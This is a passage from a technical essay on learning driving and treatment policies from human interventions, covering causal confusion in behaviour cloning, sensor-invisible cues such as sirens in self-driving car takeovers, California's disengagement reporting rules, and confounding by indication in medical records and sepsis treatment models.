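Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to feedback, in which one mistake changes the next input and makes another mistake more likely, so the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrations barely cover. If the policy errs on a fraction ε of steps in the demonstrated situations, its total number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε in the worst case. A learner that can query the expert about the situations it reaches can keep the growth to Tε. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the first bound is 100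 mistakes and the second is 1.

Spencer and colleagues also cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. The clones mostly scored within the expert's margin of error. On MountainCar, for example, the clone scored −107.8 and the expert −99.6 ± 10.9. This alone doesn't refute de Haan and colleagues, because their clones also came close to the expert's performance when not given the previous action. More relevantly, Spencer and colleagues state that they used stronger optimisation and different networks to repeat experiments in which de Haan and others had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results.

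The two explanations lead to different remedies. De Haan and colleagues would hide the brake light. Spencer and colleagues would keep it, run the policy in a simulator, and give more weight to demonstrations that resemble the situations the policy reaches. Their method works only if the human visited all of those situations at least occasionally.

### Evidence from newer robot policies

Recent work on robots with long histories favours the coverage explanation. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires it to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They also trained the network to predict this number. The network then predicted it better on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. Even the right feature became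 unreliable when the robot's history no longer resembled the demonstrations.

Mark and colleagues' method gives the policy the current frame and a few past moments. A separate model that can interpret images and text chooses those moments. The method succeeded in 53.6 per cent of trials on average over four real tasks, compared with 12.8 per cent for a policy with the full history and 14.4 per cent for one with only the current frame. On a real mug-swapping task, extra demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse, but with enough of them it matched Mark and colleagues' method.

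Some newer policies copy their past actions too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Wen and colleagues' predictability test on two kinds of policy. Regression policies, which output a single predicted action, were more predictable from their past actions than the human was. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, depended too little on their past actions.

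Torne and colleagues train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which is almost the opposite of the adversarial remedy. Their policy succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on four real tasks, while diffusion policies with history but without this extra target had almost no success on three of them. When Mark and colleagues tried the same remedy on their own tasks, its success rate averaged 31.8 per cent, and it helped little where past actions did not reveal how far the task had progressed. Engineers therefore need to measure whether a policy copies too much or too little before choosing a remedy.

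Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, have a similar problem with scenery. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of their training data. That data came from a collection of more than a million episodes, but its size did not prevent the error. The collection consists of many separate datasets, each with its own scenes and tasks, so the look of a scene often predicts the task.

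Xing and colleagues reproduced the error on a real robot. They fine-tuned a model on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first. The success rate on such swapped combinations was 20 per cent. It rose to 75 per cent after they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, and to 55 per cent when they instead generated artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint.

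Their formula shows why variety helps. Suppose two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks, and viewpoint and task are independent within each. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, a measure of variety in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks in both datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the result is one third. But variety can also do harm. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

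Other recent methods change the training target or the input. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train a policy to predict features of future frames that stay the same when the scene's appearance changes. The policy succeeded in 69.1 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a test of robustness to visual changes, 11.4 percentage points more than the best competing method. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a system that removes the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed, since other stages of a task may need them. The paper also notes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation.

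These results support Spencer and colleagues' account of what causes many failures, since these failures can occur without a hidden variable. They also support de Haan and colleagues' warning about held-out error. For takeover logs, the most useful new data would separate the real cause from the features that accompany it, such as scenes where a pedestrian appears while the brake light is off.

### When the real cause is not in the observation

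All of these remedies assume that the policy's inputs contain what it needs to choose the right action. Pfrommer and colleagues explicitly limit their work to misleading features that the learner can observe. They treat the case of a driver who reacts to honking that the visual sensors miss as a separate problem. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data.

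When the cause is hidden, a search over masks can select the misleading feature. At the invented junction, the search can keep or hide the hospital sign, but it cannot reveal the siren. With the same penalties as before, the clone that uses the sign has an average penalty of about 4.16 per approach, compared with 4.46 for the clone that ignores it, so a search that chooses masks by their returns on those streets would keep the sign. Moving the signs to random junctions before the search would remove that advantage, but the clone's stops would still be unrelated to sirens.

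## Safety-driver takeovers prompted by cues outside the vehicle's sensors

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads put safety drivers in them, who have information the cars lack. They can hear a siren, smell hot brakes and feel a wheel shake. They may know that a nearby school finishes at three o'clock, or what the engineers plan to test that afternoon. The repair engineers have to make depends on how far such a cue gets into the car's software.

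If no sensor registers the cue, the car needs new hardware or another source for the information. If a sensor registers the cue but the policy never receives the reading, engineers have to add that reading to the policy's inputs, and they can often recover past readings from old recordings. If the policy receives the reading but cannot interpret it, engineers need training examples that show what the cue means, and another sensor would not help.

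The table applies this to a car with cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors but no microphone. The entries are likely but not certain, because manufacturers equip their cars differently.

| Cue | Example | How far it gets | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens and horns | An ambulance in a side street | No sensor registers it | Microphones, and software to identify sounds |
| Gestures | A police officer waves the car on | The policy receives it but may not interpret it | Examples of gestures with their meanings |
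| Eye contact | A pedestrian looks up and waits | Often too small in the image to make out | Sharper cameras, then examples |
| Felt motion | A wheel shakes after a pothole | Motion sensors register it, but the policy may not receive it | Add the readings to the policy's inputs |
| Smell | Overheating brakes | No sensor registers it | A temperature or chemical sensor |
| Local knowledge | Children leave school at three | No sensor registers it in advance | Notes on the map, with times |
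| Operator's instruction | A dispatcher tells the driver to avoid a street | It reaches only the driver | Send the instruction to the car as well |
| Test plan | Engineers will switch off a sensor at noon | It stays in the company's files | Store the plan with the recording |

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A camera can show a dark traffic light, so the cars probably had the information they needed but failed to interpret it. Waymo responded with a software update to help them understand signals in a blackout. Hand signals present a similar problem. Waymo (2024) lists real-time response to first responders' gestures among the features it developed through research with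 emergency officials and tests on closed courses.

A self-driving car can receive instructions that don't come through its sensors. California's current rules let an emergency official mark an area for self-driving cars to avoid. The company must then direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out of it, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates these cars. If a safety driver heard about a fire over the radio and turned away from it, the log would show a takeover but not the reason for it. If the company sends the same message to the car, engineers can record it as one of the policy's inputs.

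Engineers sometimes cause faults deliberately to see how the car copes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that researchers count takeovers due to planned fault injection as a separate type, alongside those started by the vehicle or the driver. A driver who knows from the test plan that a fault is coming may brake before it has any visible effect, and a policy trained to imitate the driver could learn to associate the braking with whatever the road looked like at the time.

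A car can sometimes infer a cue it cannot sense directly from its other sensors. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a driver reacts to car horns that the learner cannot hear. The traffic ahead (F), behind (B) and to the side (S) each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is F ⊕ B ⊕ S (exclusive or), so it is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The driver's action copies the horn and always earns the full reward of 1. A car with cameras on every side can work out the horn from the traffic and do just as well. Without the side cameras, the car has no information about S, and every policy earns 0.5 on average. The siren scene resembles the second case, because nothing visible at the junction reveals the ambulance in time.

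### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements every year. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode, and companies had to report one when the car's technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language, according to Justia's copy of the *California Code of Regulations*. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) also lists the date, the vehicle's identification number and each vehicle's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

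For the siren scene, a company could have written that the test driver braked for an approaching ambulance. A reader would then know why the driver braked, but not whether the car had also detected the ambulance, because none of the fields covered that.

Researchers have used the field that records who initiated the disengagement, with very different results. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites an analysis of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016, which found that drivers initiated about half of disengagements, and a later study of Californian reports by Boggs and others, which found that humans initiated 25 per cent. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study that puts the drivers' share at 80 per cent and attributes their takeovers to discomfort with a manoeuvre or to precaution and lack of trust. The samples cover different companies and years, so the shares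 cannot be averaged.

These shares set an upper limit on how many takeovers could have been caused by cues the car did not sense. A car cannot start a disengagement because of a cue it cannot sense, so these takeovers must be among those that people initiated. In the Boggs sample, they could account for at most 25 per cent of reported disengagements, and the true share could be close to zero. No public data measure this share, and these studies do not estimate it.

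The stated causes do little to show which takeovers were prompted by cues outside the vehicle's sensors. California set no categories for causes, so each research team made its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) places almost all driver-initiated disengagements under "human factors", together with discomfort and lack of trust in the system. Braking for a siren, which reflects a real danger, would then be in the same category as braking out of nervousness, which is noise. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) uses software to extract causes and effects from the text of the 2014–2020 reports. The software can sort many more reports than a person could, but it cannot recover a cause that the company left out.

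*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* argues that researchers could identify the underlying cause of a takeover if they had the vehicle's logs. This is true when the cause is a software crash or a misjudged gap in traffic. But if the driver took over because of a siren and the car has no microphone, the log contains no more about the siren than the public report does, and probably less if the driver mentioned it to the report's writer.

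Changes in the disengagement rate are also hard to interpret. The same work points out that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not improved. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports that the robotaxi developer Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 the year before, and treats the figures as a bad sign for Nuro's planned service. Nuro drove 157,561 miles in 2025, so it had about 1.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Waymo and Cruise each had around 0.1 per 1,000 miles between December 2017 and November 2019, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. The difference could reflect worse software, but it could also reflect harder streets, more cautious drivers or a lower threshold for reporting. The DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are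 not designed for comparing companies.

The threshold for reporting takeovers may matter most. In a filing for 2016, Waymo said that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, and that it considered the vast majority of these switches routine and unrelated to safety. The public reports therefore contain only the takeovers that companies judged relevant to safety. If a driver took over to slow for a siren that turned out to be several streets away, the takeover might not appear in them.

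The reports also omit testing on private roads, testing outside California and services that already had a deployment permit. They exclude cars with driver assistance below Level 3 on the industry's scale, which the human driver has to supervise continuously, so they offer no evidence about why ordinary motorists switch off lane keeping or adaptive cruise control. The total mileage overstates how much human supervision the reports cover, because almost half of the more than 9 million test miles that companies logged in the year to November 2025 were driverless.

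The reaction times in California's disengagement reports from 2015 to 2017 don't help identify cues that the driver noticed first. California defined reaction time as the time between an alert about a technology failure and the driver taking control. When a driver brakes for a siren without an alert from the car, there is no reaction time to record.

### The rule change of 2026

Developers had complained for years that disengagements were a poor measure of progress. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) relays a Reuters report in which they called California's requirement to report disengagements neither relevant nor accurate. The state dropped the requirement on 28 April 2026 because, according to the DMV, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles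 travelled, in addition to crashes.

Under the new rule, a takeover counts only when the test driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. The DMV states that it wants to exclude precautionary takeovers. This makes sense for an agency interested in equipment failures, but it removes most of the takeovers prompted by cues the sensors miss. A car without a microphone that proceeds at a green light is working as designed, so a safety driver who brakes after hearing a siren would probably not be recording a takeover that qualifies. California's public record of takeovers was already weak evidence about such cues, and the new record will contain even fewer takeovers prompted by them.

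The DMV describes the old rule as covering every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. Waymo disputes this in its filing, quoting the DMV's explanation when it adopted the definition that the wording was meant to spare companies from reporting each routine disengagement. The old definition, which the Assembly's briefing repeats, supports Waymo's interpretation. Companies may have applied the definition differently from one another, which would be another reason to distrust comparisons between them.

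The department also drafted a much more detailed disengagement report before abandoning the idea. The draft (California DMV, 2026) would have covered takeovers that the driver simply considered appropriate. Companies would have given the software version, the coordinates, and a primary and secondary cause from a fixed list that included perception errors, emergencies and the actions of first responders. This would have made causes easier to count, but the list had no entry for something the driver perceived and the car did not. One company might have reported a takeover prompted by a siren under "emergency" and another under "perception".

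The hard-braking reports have a related gap because they cover braking by the automated system but not by the driver. Companies must give the type of object that triggered the braking, or "no recognized object". The draft delays the new reports until 120 days after the rules take effect. If the final version kept that delay, the reports became compulsory on 26 August 2026, so little data can exist yet.

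### Replaying a takeover in a simulator

After a takeover, developers want to know what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. In the simplest kind of replay, engineers run the recorded sensor data through the software again and compare its planned action with the driver's. This works up to the takeover. After that, the recording comes from a braking car, so it differs from what the sensors would have recorded if the car had kept going.

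A fuller simulation rebuilds the scene as a set of moving objects and lets the software keep driving. Engineers then check whether the simulated car hits anything or comes too close. This estimates the outcome under do(proceed), which the takeover log does not record. If the simulation contains everything relevant, it can distinguish a takeover that prevented a crash from one that made no difference.

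However, engineers build the simulated scene mainly from the car's own recordings, so it will usually lack whatever the sensors missed. At the invented junction, 90 of the 135 takeovers involved a siren, and proceeding would have caused a collision in about 45 of those 90. A simulation with every ambulance in the right place would show those collisions. If no ambulance ever came into the cameras' view, the simulation would show no collisions, and a reviewer would conclude that all 135 takeovers were unnecessary.

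Sometimes the ambulance appears on camera a few seconds later. Suppose this happens in 60 per cent of the siren takeovers and engineers can work out the ambulance's earlier path. Simulation would then reproduce about 27 of the 45 collisions. If engineers discarded the other 108 takeovers as unnecessary before training, only 27 of the remaining 892 approaches would be stops. A clone trained on these would stop 3 per cent of the time and collide in 4.8 per cent of approaches, compared with 4.3 per cent for a clone trained on the full log, so filtering the takeovers by simulation would make the policy slightly more dangerous.

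Even a simulation that includes the ambulance can give a misleading result if engineers run it only once. In about 45 of the siren takeovers, the car would have avoided a collision by luck, because the risk was one half each time. Running the scene repeatedly with small changes in the ambulance's timing would reveal that risk. The other road users also have to react realistically. An ambulance driver who saw the test car stop may have sped up, and might have braked if the car had kept going. A simulated ambulance that repeats its recorded path would not respond to what the car does.

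California's draft rule on system failures requires companies to report each one "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company cannot omit a failure on the grounds that its simulator predicted no crash. The rule does not apply to a takeover caused by a siren, because that takeover does not count as a system failure.

The driver can supply what the recording lacks. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes an application at Nvidia that requires users to complete a survey after every disengagement. They give the reason and the car's position, and rate the comfort of its sideways and lengthways movements. If a driver writes "siren from the left", engineers have a reason to add an ambulance before they run the simulation. The comfort ratings could also help with felt motion, since motion sensors record a jolt but not whether it alarmed the driver.

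### How sirens became an observed cue

Kumor and colleagues introduce their horn example by saying that self-driving cars rely solely on cameras or laser scanners and ignore sound, which was already out of date for at least one company when the paper appeared. In November 2015, according to New Atlas, Google's self-driving project (later Waymo) described a library of siren sounds and software to identify them and slow the car.

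By July 2017, Waymo had fitted its minivans with an audio detection system of its own design. It reported that the new sensors could detect sounds twice as far away as the previous set could, and it was training software to work out which direction a siren came from (Waymo, 2017). Waymo's reason was that drivers often hear an emergency vehicle before they see it, which is also why sirens are a hidden cue in other cars.

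The right response to a siren depends on its direction. In Waymo's example, a car pulls over for a siren behind it but yields at a junction for one ahead. If the record included the direction, there would no longer be reason for a system such as Zhao and colleagues' to treat a driver as unreliable for responding in these two ways.

A later Waymo safety report, quoted in POLICE Magazine, puts the equipment's range at up to hundreds of feet. An ambulance traveling at 40 miles an hour covers 300 feet in about five seconds, which leaves only a little time to react. *Vehicle Sensor Modules with External Audio Receivers*, a 2024 Waymo patent document, describes a roof unit with one microphone near the front and another on each side. This design may not match the equipment on cars in use, but Waymo tells passengers on a help page that its cars use audio to detect police and emergency vehicles.

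None of these documents gives the proportion of sirens that the system misses or the number of false alarms. Both would affect what a policy learns. Suppose a detector at the invented junction flags 95 per cent of approaches with a siren and 2 per cent of those without one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the driver's. If the clone receives the detector's output as well as the camera view, it learns to stop on 76 per cent of flagged approaches and 5.5 per cent of the others.

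| | Collisions | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without a detector | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| Clone with a detector, sampling its actions | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| Clone with a detector, taking its most probable action | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| Overseer | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Without the siren detector, the clone that always took its most probable action never stopped. With a fairly accurate detector, the same rule does better than the overseer, because the policy stops for every siren the detector flags and no longer copies the driver's lapses and nervous stops. No amount of extra camera data could have produced this improvement.

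The improvement covers only the sounds that the detector identifies. Waymo's documents mention sirens and emergency vehicles, but not horns, screeching tyres or a shout from the pavement, which its microphones presumably also pick up. If the software passes on only a siren's presence and direction, a safety driver's reaction to a horn is still unexplained, though engineers could look for the horn in the audio if Waymo had stored it.

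Adding a microphone does not reveal which past takeovers involved a siren. Suppose engineers combine 1,000 old approaches with 1,000 new ones and enter "no siren" wherever the old log has no audio. All 135 old takeovers then count as stops without a siren. The clone's probability of stopping when the detector registers no siren rises from 5.5 to 9.7 per cent, so it brakes needlessly almost twice as often at quiet green lights. Marking the old entries as unknown, or leaving those approaches out, would avoid the error.

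## Confounding by indication in clinical records

Doctors, like safety drivers, act on things that nobody writes down. A doctor may start a drug because a patient looks grey and answers slowly. The record includes the prescription and the blood pressure, but not these signs. Patients who show them are also more likely to die, so treated patients can have worse outcomes than untreated ones even when the drug helps.

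Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, a bias that arises because the reason for giving a treatment also predicts the patient's outcome. Greenland and Neutra used the term in *Control of confounding in the assessment of medical technology* (1980), three years before the Olli Miettinen paper that reviewers often credit for it. Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies*, describe the drug as a marker for the condition that triggers its use. They add that the problem is worst for a drug's intended effects. Blood clots were an unintended effect of early contraceptive pills, and doctors prescribed the pills without clots in mind, so the reason for the prescription had little to do with the risk of a clot.

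Some invented numbers show how large the bias can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 of them look gravely ill at the bedside. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 40 to 30 per cent in those 200, and from 5 to 2.5 per cent in the other 800. Doctors treat 90 per cent of the patients who look gravely ill and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
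|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks gravely ill (200) | 180 | 54 | 20 | 8 |
| Does not (800) | 80 | 2 | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 260 | 56 | 740 | 44 |

In the records, 21.5 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 5.9 per cent of untreated ones. The treatment appears to more than triple the risk of death, although it helps both groups.

*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* reports a preliminary analysis from Finland in which men who took diuretics, which make the body shed water, died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of men who did not. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, in men who had taken low doses for a year or less before follow-up ended. A harmful drug would normally do more damage at higher doses over longer periods, so it is more likely that doctors prescribed diuretics for symptoms in men who were already very ill.

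### Clinicians and overseers

The medical problem corresponds closely to learning from takeovers.

| Clinical records | Oversight of an agent |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Overseer |
| Treatment | Takeover |
| No treatment | Agent stays in control |
| Unrecorded bedside impression | Hidden cue |
| Health record | Mixed control log |
| Death or recovery | Collision or safe passage |

Clinical records differ from oversight data because a clinician treats a patient rather than correcting an agent. An untreated illness takes its own course, and no one can rerun it. When an overseer does not intervene in a self-driving car, however, the car's software chooses the next action, and engineers can replay that choice or change the software. Health records also have no entry like a_agent, the action that the human overrode.

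Outcomes also take longer to appear in medicine, sometimes years, and the patient may receive many other treatments in the meantime. A collision usually happens within seconds of the decision that caused it. But hospital deaths are common enough to count, while a test fleet may record very few collisions.

Medical records sometimes contain the reason for a treatment, but not in a form that a learning algorithm can easily use. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, warns that the indication may be absent or recorded only in free text.

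Even a perfect randomised experiment would not give an algorithm the information that a doctor perceives but the experiment does not record. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that doctors often use visual or auditory cues from the patient. A doctor can therefore outperform the best rule that uses only the recorded variables, just as an overseer who hears sirens can outperform a car that cannot hear them.

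### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

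The rule was accurate for patients who would receive that care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if it sent them home. In the notation used earlier, the model estimated P(death | asthma), but the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(send home)). This differs from the usual confounding by indication because the reason for treatment was in the data, while the treatment was missing from the model's inputs.

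The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could also have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that no one would notice, for example about pregnant women.

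Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also received earlier or more intensive care.

An expert can delete the asthma term or replace it with one that raises the predicted risk. Deletion removes the false benefit, but asthma then has no effect on the predicted risk, although Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics are at much higher risk outside hospital. To replace the term, the expert has to get the right figure from elsewhere, because the data probably contain few asthmatics whom doctors sent home. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error, since those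 patients received the same care as the patients in the training data.

Takeovers can produce the same reversal. Suppose the overseer at the invented junction listens harder near the hospital sign and stops for 99 per cent of sirens there, but still for 90 per cent elsewhere. The expected collision rate is then 0.13 per cent with the sign and 0.26 per cent without it. A model that predicts collisions from the sign would predict half the risk on approaches with a sign as on those without. Without an overseer, the rates would be 12.5 and 2.6 per cent, so the approaches with a sign are almost five times as dangerous.

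### Laboratory orders as traces of a doctor's concern

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted three-year survival in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with survival. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of them the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test.

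Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4 per cent survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4 per cent of those with a high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Survival varied even more with the time between tests. It was 78.9 per cent for a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, but above 95 per cent for abnormal counts taken at least a year after.

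These comparisons come from deliberately simple models, which used one kind of test along with age, sex and race. A model with a full medical history might rely less on timing. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the association with the hour.

A hidden cue can leave a trace in the data even when no one records the cue itself. A safety driver who hears a faint siren may move a foot over the brake several seconds before pressing it, and a pedal sensor could record that movement. But such traces depend on habits. If a hospital began testing every inpatient at 4 a.m., the hour of a test would no longer suggest that a doctor was worried, and a model that relied on it would overestimate the risk for many patients. The brake light becomes unreliable in much the same way when the clone takes over the driving.

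Selecting records for completeness causes a related bias. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared patients by the grade anaesthetists gave their overall health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. A study that accepts only patients with plenty of data will therefore over-represent sick ones. A driving team that saves full recordings mainly after takeovers would get a similarly skewed sample.

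### A drug comparison that a trial did not confirm

Psaty and colleagues use a study of people with high blood pressure to show how researchers try to control for the reason behind a prescription. The study compared patients who had had a first heart attack with similar patients who had not. Patients who took calcium channel blockers had 1.87 times the heart attack risk of those who took diuretics. But doctors also prescribe calcium channel blockers for angina, chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, and angina itself raises the risk of a heart attack.

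One remedy was to leave out everyone with known cardiovascular disease. Among the remaining patients, the ratio was 1.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 2.39) after adjustment for smoking, diabetes and other factors. Another remedy was to compare calcium channel blockers with beta-blockers, which doctors use for both high blood pressure and angina. The ratio for that comparison was 1.78 before adjustment and 1.57 after.

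Psaty and colleagues concluded that they had adequately controlled for confounding by indication. They also argued that hidden severity was unlikely to explain their results, because the risk rose with higher doses of calcium channel blockers but fell with higher doses of beta-blockers.

ALLHAT, a randomised trial published in 2002, compared amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, with a diuretic in about 33,000 people with high blood pressure. The relative risk of a heart attack or death from coronary disease was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.07. The observational estimate for nearly the same comparison had been 1.58.

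Hidden reasons for prescribing could explain the difference between the observational study and the trial, but so could differences in the drugs and patients. Patients in the observational study took short-acting calcium channel blockers, while the trial used amlodipine, which is long-acting. The trial also included people with existing heart disease. A team comparing takeovers with a later experiment would have the same problem if the software had changed in between.

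### Learning sepsis treatment from intensive-care records

The best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and others described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its developers estimated that its choices were on average better than the doctors'. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

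Unrecorded severity could produce that second result even if the policy were worse than the doctors. In the invented records above, treatment appears harmful, so a learner would recommend never giving it. Of the patients whose doctors happened to follow this advice, 5.9 per cent died, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000 patients. The policy therefore appears to save about four lives in every hundred, but 12 per cent of patients would die if doctors followed it for everyone. Reweighting by the nominal propensity would still give 5.9 per cent, just as it gave the wrong collision rate at the junction.

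Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, identifies confounding by indication as the central problem in learning treatment from acute-care data, where the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. Algorithms that avoid actions with little support in the data, such as CQL, do not solve it. Agreement between several methods of estimating a policy's value does not solve it either, because they can all depend on the same incomplete record.

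Estimates of this kind can also rest on very few patients. Importance sampling, a common method, gives weight to recorded treatments that match the new policy. If a doctor's dose has an independent 50% chance of matching a fixed policy at each step, only one patient in 4,096, on average, will match it at all 12 steps.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a more specific hidden cue, which it calls the palliative confounder. When doctors and a patient's family decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, staff may reduce the drugs that support circulation while the patient's blood chemistry gets worse. If the data don't include that decision, a model can learn that reducing support is the right response to worsening chemistry. The usual measure of prediction error won't expose this fault, because the model will predict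 the doctors' actions well, so the paper proposes counterfactual audits to look for it.

A policy developed for intensive care may also lack the data it needs in other settings. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarises an attempt to transfer the AI Clinician to emergency departments. In those departments, fewer than 1 per cent of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49 per cent received no treatment.

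Recent studies still rely mostly on old records. *TECM* (2025) applied five algorithms to the use of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, in surgical patients with sepsis. It reports significant reductions in deaths and time in hospital for all five, but these are estimates from two existing databases, and no patient was treated on an algorithm's advice. Everyone in the training group had received heparin, so the comparison does not depend on whom doctors chose to treat. But doctors also chose the doses, and may have had unrecorded reasons for them.

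*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) is closer to a test in practice. It compares the treatment plans of critical-care physicians who did and did not see an AI system's advice, to measure how the advice changes their decisions, including those about treatments the system did not mention. The study estimates the value of the AI's recommendations from held-out records because the experiment does not measure whether patients recover, so hidden severity is again a problem.

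None of these studies shows that a learned sepsis policy improved patients' outcomes in a prospective trial. Zhao's review finds few prospective evaluations across healthcare reinforcement learning, and most of the randomised ones concern mobile health messages, where a bad choice does little harm. Zhao recommends a silent deployment before a trial, in which the system makes recommendations that clinicians do not see. Driving teams can do the same by running new software in a car that a human drives. Either test shows where the software and the human disagree, but not which of them had information the other lacked.

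### Comparing active treatments

*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, recommends several study designs to counter confounding by indication. One is the active comparison that Psaty and colleagues made with beta-blockers. In this design, researchers compare two drugs that doctors give for the same condition, so both groups have a reason for treatment.

For takeovers, the closest equivalent is to compare two kinds of correction, such as hard and gentle braking, because in both cases the overseer had noticed something. The log would need to record the type and force of each correction and the overseer's reason for it, so that engineers could check whether the reasons were similar.

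Engineers cannot use this design to learn whether the overseer should have acted at all, which is usually what they want to know. The overseer's choice between two corrections may also depend on the hidden cue, such as a siren's direction, and the two groups would then face different dangers.

The medical analogy fits better when engineers compare two software versions. They can assign versions to cars at random, which would be difficult for most medical treatments. They would have to record the version, driver, route and how the version was assigned for every drive, and count collisions as well as takeovers. They should also keep drivers from knowing which version is running, because a driver who distrusts the new one may take over sooner.

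### Emulating a target trial

In 2016, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out a method for analysing observational data as an imitation of a randomised trial. Researchers first describe the trial they would have liked to run: who can enter, which treatments they compare, when follow-up starts, and which outcome they count. They then apply those rules to the records and adjust for recorded differences between the groups to substitute for random assignment.

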